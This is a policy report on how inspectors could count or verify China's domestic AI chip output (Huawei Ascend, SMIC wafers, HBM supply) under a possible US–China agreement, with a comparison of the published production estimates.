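# Monitoring China's domestic AI chip production under a US–China agreement

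## How China makes an AI chip, and what an agreement could limit

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, sold in one package with the memory that supplies its data. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs Ascend, China's leading line of AI chips. The American company Nvidia makes more powerful chips and sells far more of them, but the United States restricts what Nvidia may ship to China. Much of the computing power that Chinese AI developers can add therefore depends on what Chinese factories produce. If the two countries agreed to limit that production, the United States would want a way to check that China was complying.

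The US and China have no such agreement. Checking compliance with one would require counting output at some point in the chain of factories that turns blank silicon into finished servers, and the count would differ at each point.

### From design to server

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is a convenient chip to follow because Chinese plants can supply all its main parts. Epoch AI, a research institute that models chip supply, says it has two compute dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) of roughly 400 square millimetres each.

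Huawei's engineers first design the chip's circuit layout. A mask shop then turns the layout into photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip with light. There are no chips to count at this stage, but the masks for an Ascend AI chip differ from those for a phone processor, so an inspector could later use them to tell what a production line is making.

The masks go to SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). SMIC builds up the circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across, over a period of months. The industry usually measures a plant's capacity or activity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter the line each month. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet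 machines and has to expose each of its finest layers several times, which slows the line and adds chances for error. Its 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class processes, the "advanced nodes" discussed here, all work this way. Epoch AI places the 950 on SMIC's N+3 process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

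Before the wafer is cut, a machine tests each die with fine probes. The share that passes is the yield. Defects are spread fairly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as die area increases. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres. Its successor, the 950, has smaller ones, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, whereas the 950 has to rely far more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

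Other plants make the memory. An AI chip carries several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Each HBM stack is a column of memory dies on a base die. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and XMC, a smaller firm, both make HBM. Stacking has its own yield, since one bad layer or joint can spoil a column of otherwise good dies.

Not every Ascend needs HBM, so an inspector who counted only HBM stacks would miss some of the chips. The 950PR has the same compute dies as the 950DT, but Epoch AI believes it uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Part of the evidence is a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. In Epoch AI's model, the 950PR makes up half of the Ascends that Huawei will produce in 2026.

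In advanced packaging, a plant mounts compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon wiring layer with thousands of fine connections, and seals them into one device. SJ Semiconductor, Tongfu Microelectronics and JCET are among the Chinese companies that sell packaging services, though how much Ascend work each of them does is much less clear than SMIC's role. A failure at this stage is expensive because it usually ruins the good dies and memory in the package. The packages that pass a final electrical test are finished AI chips, or units, ready to mount on a board.

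Huawei then builds the units into servers and larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so that they work as one machine. By this point the chips are spread across many boards and buildings, so it is better to count China's monthly output at an earlier stage of production.

A 910C packaged in China can contain foreignparts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of one found compute dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. A count of Chinese production taken at the packaging plant would include such a chip, but a count taken at SMIC would not. Any agreement would have to say which stage defines a domestically produced chip, and that choice would determine how to treat parts that Huawei bought or smuggled in before the agreement began.

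### Wafers, dies, units and H100-equivalents

People quote Chinese output in four different measures, and a rough calculation for a single wafer shows how much they differ. The standard approximation for the number of die sites on a round wafer of diameter *d*, with dies of area *A*, is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term allows for sites lost at the edge. A simple model of yield is e^(−AD), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The table assumes 0.2 defects per square centimetre for both chips, which is an illustrative value and not an estimate of SMIC's real defect rate.

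| From one 300 mm wafer | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area of one compute die | about 400 mm² | about 665 mm² |
| Die sites | 143 | 80 |
| Share that work, at the assumed defect rate | 45% | 26% |
| Working dies | 64 | 21 |
| Units, at two dies each and with no packaging losses | 32 | 10 or 11 |
| H100-equivalents | about 16 | about 8.5 |

The last row converts units into computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI rates the 950 at roughly half an H100. Its modelled total for 2026 is 1.5 million units, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. If each 950 counts as half an H100, that total implies about 0.8 for each older 910C.

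One wafer can therefore be counted as 143 dies, 64 dies, 32 units or 16 H100-equivalents, and confusing these measures can produce an error of up to a factor of nine. The conversion rates between them also change over time. If SMIC's yield on the 950 rose from 45% to 60%, the same number of wafers would give a third more chips. Epoch AI points out that the H100-equivalent compares chips on paper, without accounting for memory or software. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so an Ascend probably does less useful work than its rating suggests.

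### Declaring, capping or halting

An agreement could require China to declare its AI chip output, cap it, or halt it. China would give up more with each of these commitments than with the one before, but a cap would probably be the hardest for inspectors to check.

A declaration is a formal statement of plants, stocks and output, which inspectors then check. China might list the lines that process Ascend wafers, the plants that stack HBM and the plants that package units, with production figures for each quarter. Since a declaration doesn't limit production, a 10% error in either direction does little harm. Inspectors could check a sample of the figures by counting wafer starts for a few days, then seeing whether the dies that SMIC recorded as shipped match those that a packaging plant recorded as received. It is harder to check that the list is complete, because accurate records at the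 listed plants don't show whether China left one out.

Under a cap, the same figures become a legal limit, so accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose the limit is one million units a year and inspectors can count to within 10%. China could make 100,000 extra chips, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s if they were all 950s, and the United States could not prove it. China also could not easily clear itself if an honest count came out high. To narrow the margin, inspectors would have to measure at more than one stage and check that what entered a plant equals what left it plus scrap and stock, which is called a material balance. For the 950, they would count two working compute dies for every unit, plus the dies lost in packaging. They would also need the true yield at each stage, because a plant could hide good chips by overstating its scrap.

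The negotiators would also have to choose whether to cap units, advanced-node wafers or computing power. Huawei's roadmap, as Epoch AI reads it, doubles performance with each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970, planned for the end of 2028, would deliver four times as much as the 950. A cap on units agreed in 2026 would therefore let China's yearly addition of computing power quadruple without a breach. A cap on advanced-node wafers would limit that growth better. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei has to get most of the fourfold gain from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which would use more wafers. But as yields improved, China could still make more chips from the same number of wafers. A cap on computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, would come closest to what Washington presumably cares about, but inspectors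 would have to establish the real performance of every new model as well as how many were made.

To verify a halt, inspectors need to confirm that a line is idle or has switched to another product, but they don't need to estimate how many chips it could have made. They can repeat this yes-or-no check as often as access allows. An idle line is fairly easy to recognise. A change of product is harder to verify. SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced nodes, and China would be unlikely to stop making those for an AI agreement, so inspectors would have to confirm that the wafers carry phone dies and not Ascend dies. They could do this by checking die size or the masks in use, without seeing the full process. CXMT raises a similar problem, since a memory plant can stop stacking HBM and keep making ordinary memory.

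A halt also has to apply to a specific stage of production from a specific date. If SMIC started no new Ascend wafers from tomorrow, the wafers already in the line would keep coming out for months, and packaging plants could keep assembling chips from stockpiled dies until they ran out of memory chips. The agreement could allow this and require China to declare the leftover stock, which would bring back some of the counting that a halt otherwise avoids. Or it could stop packaging at the same time and put the unpackaged dies under seal.

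### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese leaders now talk about AI, but their agenda covers models and how people use them, not chip production. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping set up what the White House calls a "super intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides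 to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The United States has continued to act alone on chips. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the length of the numbers it handles.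 The rule also requires licences for certain advanced computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it tightens controls on foundries and packaging companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. That would be about 1,500 Ascend 950s. The rule shows that American regulators already set limits in computing power rather than numbers of chips, and they might well do the same in a negotiation, but it does not give them a count of what SMIC or CXMT produces.

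Beijing objected and warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi nonetheless met cordially for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In its official account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the American chip restrictions.

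Trump told the assembled leaders on the same day that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Soon afterwards, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026). The two statements need not conflict, because a bilateral production agreement would not be global regulation. But Trump also ruled out any rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a reciprocal cap on chips could well fit that description, since it would bind Nvidia as well as Huawei.

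The closest the Shenzhen talks came to a limit was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also told CNBC that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, "as they try to build out their own chip stack" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, Washington will learn less each year from its export controls about how much computing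 power China has.

The presidents planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they had to settle tariff cuts and the fate of a trade truce. That meeting was still days away when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December. The public accounts of the September summit, the Shenzhen meeting and the preparations for Miami do not mention monitoring chip production, or any offer by either side to declare, cap or halt it.

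## Outside estimates of how many AI chips China makes

Nobody outside China has published a direct count of Huawei's Ascend chips. The public figures are official assessments, leaked company plans and model estimates. They range from 200,000 to a million chips for 2025, and from about 250,000 to "a few million" for 2026. Much of the spread arises because analysts counted different things, though they also disagree about what Chinese factories can do.

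Almost all the figures cover Huawei alone. 3DTested gives two second-hand figures for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. Unnamed Bloomberg sources said the company aimed for 500,000 units in 2026, and Goldman Sachs estimated 142,000 for 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic output of AI computing power at about 80%. If that share held in 2026, Epoch's 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei would imply about 1.1 million for the whole country.

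### What US officials have said

The best-known official figure is 200,000 chips for 2025, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave to Congress in June of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Trump admin renegotiating Chips Act contracts* paraphrased him as saying that the figure included chips for the latest smartphones. It can't include them, because Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defined Lutnick's number more narrowly at a House hearing on 12 June. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether the number was the government's formal estimate, and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according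 to TahawulTech. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned Congress not to take comfort from the figure because China was catching up quickly.

Kessler's answer does not make clear whether "capacity" included chips built around dies from TSMC. In an August letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) took it to mean what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". The research firm Rhodium Group similarly contrasted the 200,000 figure from US government sources with projections of 700,000 or more that included TSMC's contribution.

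Six months later, the same administration had a far larger estimate. Officials involved in the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China had concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which relayed the figure from Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). The Bloomberg report also cited one person familiar with the deliberations, who said President Trump had decided to allow the sales partly because Huawei already offered comparable systems. On 12 December the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick again. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, "or even at all", and asked for a briefing on the evidence by mid-January.

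No US agency appears to have published an estimate for 2026, or the analysis behind either earlier number. Kessler returned to the House in July, but his prepared testimony (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) covered penalties, staffing and tariffs and gave no figure for Huawei's or China's output. The Select Committee's August letter had proposed that the intelligence agencies assess China's chip capacity every year, at medium or high confidence, to guide export rules. If the agencies produce such an assessment, they have not published it.

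### Leaked production plans

Bloomberg published the fullest leak of Huawei's plans in late September 2025, in a story that Gulf News also ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said Huawei would make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 level, and use up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, compared with up to one million in 2025.

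The two figures for 2026 are consistent. Each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million. Huawei also hoped to make 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies each, which would use the other 400,000. The 1.6 million dies therefore meant 700,000 chips, and someone who mistook the die count for a chip count would overestimate the planned number of chips by more than a factor of two. The die total also included dies Huawei already had in inventory, so Huawei could have met its target even if its suppliers made fewer than 1.6 million dies that year.

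The plan was soon out of date, because by the first quarter of 2026 Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR, which the leak had not mentioned. Epoch AI cites a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the chips in 2026, and a Wall Street Journal report that it expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. Bloomberg linked the four-die chip to the 950DT, but Epoch counts only two compute dies in the 950DT. Perhaps the sources were also counting the smaller dies that handle a chip's connections, which seem to be visible in the purported photograph of the 950PR.

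These figures are all Huawei's targets or forecasts. Bloomberg's sources said the company had struggled for much of 2025 to ship the 910C, so they are weak evidence of how many chips it later made.

### Models built on wafers and memory

Investment banks tend to estimate how many wafers a month SMIC allocates to Huawei's Ascend chips, then convert that number into chips, much as the earlier table did for a single wafer. At that table's illustrative defect rate, 10,000 wafers a month would make 3.8 million Ascend 950s a year, or about 1.3 million 910Cs. Doubling the assumed number of wafers doubles the estimate, and the method assumes that Huawei can get enough memory for every chip.

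In 2025, while seeking permission to sell in China, Nvidia gave the US government a report on Huawei. The Wire China reviewed the report and found no new modelling by Nvidia. The figures came from Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and other Wall Street firms, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The report put Huawei's sales at 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and one million in 2025. It also projected that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month.

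Nvidia had an obvious interest in a high estimate. Lennart Heim, who researches chip policy, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could get that many chips made in China. That is a good objection to high estimates of Chinese-made output in 2024, but a weaker one to a forecast for 2026, since SMIC may have improved in the meantime.

SemiAnalysis's own model counts memory as well as dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the older 910B, and projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would run short of HBM before it could finish them all. They forecast a fall in 2026 because foreign HBM would be gone and CXMT's memory would be enough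 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

The same piece gives a figure of more than five million 910Cs for 2026, which is probably the origin of the claim that China will make about five million AI chips that year. The figure is a hypothetical, not a forecast. Patel and colleagues estimated how many 910Cs Huawei could produce if it could get HBM for every advanced die China was able to make, to show how much the memory shortage was limiting production. The figure also leaves out China's other AI chips, so it isn't an estimate for the whole industry.

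Other people's assumptions can similarly come to be treated as estimates. A December 2025 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It used very generous numbers to show that Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. It described the 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier.

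Epoch AI's model, published in 2026, estimates China's production at 800,000 units for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. The table compares these figures with the other estimates.

| Source | Published | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2024** | | | | |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped | Model |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | Report given to US government in 2025 | 200,000–450,000 | Huawei AI chips sold | Compiled from others |
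| **2025** | | | | |
| US Commerce Department, via TahawulTech | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend production capacity | Official assessment, method unpublished |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Sept 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs for customers and Huawei's own use | Unnamed sources |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped | Model |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | Report given to US government in 2025 | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold | Compiled from others |
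| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Model |
| **2026** | | | | |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support | Model |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Sept 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs planned, within a total of up to 1.6 million dies | Unnamed sources |
| US officials, via Tom's Hardware | Dec 2025 | "A few million" | 910Cs that Huawei could make | One unnamed source |
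| Tom's Hardware, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs that Huawei plans to ship | Press report |
| Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends that Huawei expects to ship | Press report |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends produced | Model |

The rows are not all independent. Nvidia's report drew on SemiAnalysis. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese HBM capacity, and its total for 2026 includes the reported 750,000 950PRs. Epoch notes that its total agrees with the Wall Street Journal's, but both are based partly on what Huawei expected to ship, so an inspector couldn't treat them as two separate measurements.

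### Why the figures diverge

Participants in this debate often confuse dies with units. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's report put the stockpile at two to three million "AI chips", and Moolenaar's December letter refers to nearly three million "chips". Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

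Estimates also count chips at different points in production. A die that SMIC finishes in autumn may wait for memory and reach a customer the following year. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC alone was producing enough dies in 2025 for almost 1.5 million chips, while Huawei shipped 805,000. Under an agreement that capped dies, the production counted that year would have been nearly twice as high as under one that capped finished chips.

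Foreign parts explain some of the gap between Commerce's 200,000 and the models' 800,000. If the official number covers only chips with Chinese-made dies, it could be consistent with a much larger total that includes chips with TSMC dies. But Patel and colleagues, who knew about the TSMC dies, still called the 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They thought SMIC needed to give Ascend only a small share of its advanced lines to pass a million dies, and expected it to do so by early 2026. So the narrower definition doesn't settle the disagreement. Commerce and SemiAnalysis seem to have disagreed about how well SMIC's lines were working, and only SMIC's wafer and yield records could show who was right.

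SemiAnalysis and Epoch have similar forecasts for the number of chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecasts 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch forecasts 240,000. The match is partly luck, because Epoch's 950DT needs four HBM stacks while the 910C needs eight, so Epoch is assuming far fewer stacks. Epoch's total for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million chips, because it includes chips with memory that SemiAnalysis ruled out. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign memory to be gone by the end of 2025. It also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then built the 950PR around it.

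### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million

Epoch estimates how much memory of each kind Huawei could obtain in 2026 and assigns it to the Ascend model that can use it. It rates each chip in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on eight-bit numbers by the H100's. The 910C cannot handle that format directly, so Epoch compares the two chips on sixteen-bit numbers instead. The last column below splits Epoch's total among the four groups, using the rough ratios given earlier (0.5 for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C).

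| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

The 950PR line is a reported shipping plan. Epoch adds only its judgement that, by early 2026, CXMT was making enough ordinary low-power memory for hundreds of thousands of these chips.

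For the 910C, Epoch starts with the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before American controls took effect, and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Epoch assumes that only 80% of packages work, so those chips would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs at the same packaging yield. Smuggled HBM had also gone into the 2025 chips in place of some of the old stock, which left enough for another 150,000 910Cs.

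The leftover is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the original stacks instead of 80%, the leftover would fall from enough for 280,000 chips to enough for 150,000. At 90%, it would be enough for 410,000. Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows the share to within ten percentage points.

To estimate how much restricted HBM was smuggled to China, Epoch used the published monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that analysts suspect of selling it there. Epoch treated revenue above each company's usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converted it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed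 this route had closed after they exposed it, but that others might exist.

Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT was expanding quickly during 2026, and Epoch assumes that it reached each year's estimated capacity only at the end of that year. Epoch also assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so a wafer that CXMT started in August could not become part of a finished Ascend before 2027. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high, or close to a million chips. Both are sensible, but if CXMT expanded two or three months earlier than Epoch assumes, many more chips would have been finished in 2026.

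The number also depends on which version of the 950DT Huawei makes. Epoch assumes the version with 96 GB of memory. The same memory dies would be enough for only about 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

Epoch's median estimate for Huawei is just under 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, rising to 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Epoch's median for Nvidia is 23 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of that is about 1.4 million. Huawei's upper limit is probably lower, because the 6% case presumably combines high output from Huawei with low output from Nvidia. These estimates are precise enough to support Epoch's conclusion that Huawei is far behind, but not to enforce a cap.

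The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, seems to have reached a similar estimate. It expected Huawei to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, according to Senate testimony that the Hudson Institute published that June. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip that Epoch rates at 6.75 times the speed of a 950 on four-bit numbers. By that ratio, Epoch's 1.07 million 950s would equal about 160,000 B300s, the top of the Institute for Progress's range, before counting any 910Cs. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may have converted the chips differently.

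Epoch's build-up also shows how much the count depends on the definition of a Chinese chip. Huawei's output in 2026 would be 240,000 if the agreement counted only chips with Chinese HBM, and 990,000 if it also counted the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese. Counting every 950, whatever its memory, gives 1.07 million, and counting every Ascend that Huawei finishes gives 1.5 million. China would comply with a cap of one million chips under the first two definitions and exceed it under the other two. The definition matters even more for computing power, since the chips with Chinese HBM supply only about a seventh of Epoch's 880,000 H100-equivalents.

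### A check against revenue

Sales figures provide a check on chip estimates that doesn't depend on wafer or memory data. Huawei reportedly expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, an average of about $8,000 a chip if it sells 1.5 million.

That is low. At the prices reported around the start of the year, Epoch's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would alone bring in about $12.5 billion, or about $10,600 each on average. Epoch found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000, at which the 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion and bring the total to about $19 billion. The higher price reported in September would roughly double the $12.5 billion to $25 billion.

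The comparison could mean that Huawei will sell many fewer chips than Epoch thinks it will make, but timing and prices could also explain the gap. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of the year, so much of the revenue from it may fall in 2027. If all of it did, the remaining $12.5 billion would almost match Huawei's expectation. Large customers also probably pay less than the reported prices, and a price quoted in January or September may not hold for the whole year.

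Huawei also keeps some chips for itself. Bloomberg's sources said that about 100,000 of the 300,000 910Cs planned for 2025 were for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. If Huawei again kept a third of its chips in 2026, and earned no chip revenue from them, the $19 billion would fall to about $12.6 billion. Even the $25 billion would fall to less than $17 billion, and a discount of a little under 30% would explain the remaining gap.

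The $12 billion is only an expectation, and it may include boards or servers as well as bare chips, in which case it would correspond to fewer chips. So many adjustments are possible that the revenue figure is too imprecise to distinguish an output of 1.5 million chips from one of a million. It is stronger evidence against the largest claims. Three million chips at $10,600 each would bring in about $32 billion, so for revenue to be only $12 billion, Huawei would have to give away or keep well over half of the chips it made.

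## Counting processor wafers at SMIC and Huawei-linked plants

Every Ascend die made in China begins as a blank wafer, and SMIC handles almost all the known production, so counting wafers there would detect Chinese-made processors early. But SMIC makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on the same advanced lines, so inspectors would also have to find out which wafers carry Ascend dies and how many of those dies work.

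### What SMIC reports

SMIC is a listed company and publishes results every quarter. At the end of 2025 it could process about 1.06 million wafers a month, according to KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins*. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* gives capacity in 8-inch equivalents and counts each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 of them, so the total equals about 470,000 12-inch wafers a month, the size used for Ascend dies.

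TrendForce (2025) relayed a breakdown of SMIC's third-quarter 2025 revenue by region and by wafer size. That revenue comes from every kind of chip SMIC makes, and 12-inch wafers brought in 77% of it. Neither split separates 7 nm wafers from 28 nm wafers.

A surge in Ascend production wouldn't be noticeable in the total either. Huawei reportedly plans to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, which would take roughly 2,700 wafers a month (the calculation is below), or 0.6% of SMIC's capacity. The share of capacity in use rose by 3.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2025 alone, so even a doubling of SMIC's Ascend output would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

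SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that demand in the second quarter of 2026 came mostly from AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs, such as power-management parts and components for optical links, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he gave a similar account in November. Zhao was explaining growth, so his remarks are compatible with a large and steady output of Ascend dies. SMIC also has a reason not to talk about Huawei, which is under American sanctions.

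### What die analysis has shown

The best physical evidence about SMIC's advanced lines comes from the processors in Huawei phones. SMIC has published no roadmap that names its 5 nm-class processes, so analysts buy the phones, remove the processors and examine slices of them under an electron microscope. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that SMIC made the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, on its N+3 process. Epoch AI believes SMIC uses the same process for the Ascend 950.

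SemiAnalysis's own laboratory then took the chip apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured a die of about 140 mm² whose finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm. SMIC's older lithography machines can't directly print lines that close together. The measurements are consistent with quadruple patterning, which creates four lines from each line the machine prints.

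These teardowns prove that SMIC can make N+3 chips and sell them in a commercial product. They don't show how many wafers SMIC processed or how many dies it threw away. They also identify the process but not the plant, which matters more if other foundries start using the process. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. Tom's Hardware, writing after SMIC's second-quarter results, still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class chips. Both could be true, since a licence comes well before volume production. If Hua Hong does make chips with SMIC's process, their dies might look the same under a microscope as SMIC's.

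### Plants tied to Huawei

Huawei also appears to be building its own plants. In May 2025 the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 and found three large new chip plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen. Two reportedly belong to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, a memory company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The newspaper reported that Huawei was believed to run the third to make 7 nm Kirin and Ascend processors.

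Sources told DIGITIMES that the plant described as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. If they are right, it may be a memory plant, in which case inspectors would have to count something other than processor wafers there. The images show only the outside of the building, so they can't establish what it makes.

Ownership records are of little help in identifying Huawei-linked plants. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* notes that SiCarrier is wholly owned by a Shenzhen city investment company, according to the Chinese corporate registry, but the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. DIGITIMES counts another nine production plants at three companies it associates with Huawei: five at SiEn, two at Pengxinwei and two at Pensun. Eight of the nine process 300 mm wafers. SiEn specialises in chips for connected devices, so several of the plants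 are probably unrelated to Ascend. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* places Pengxinwei's and Pensun's plants in the same area as the Guanlan site.

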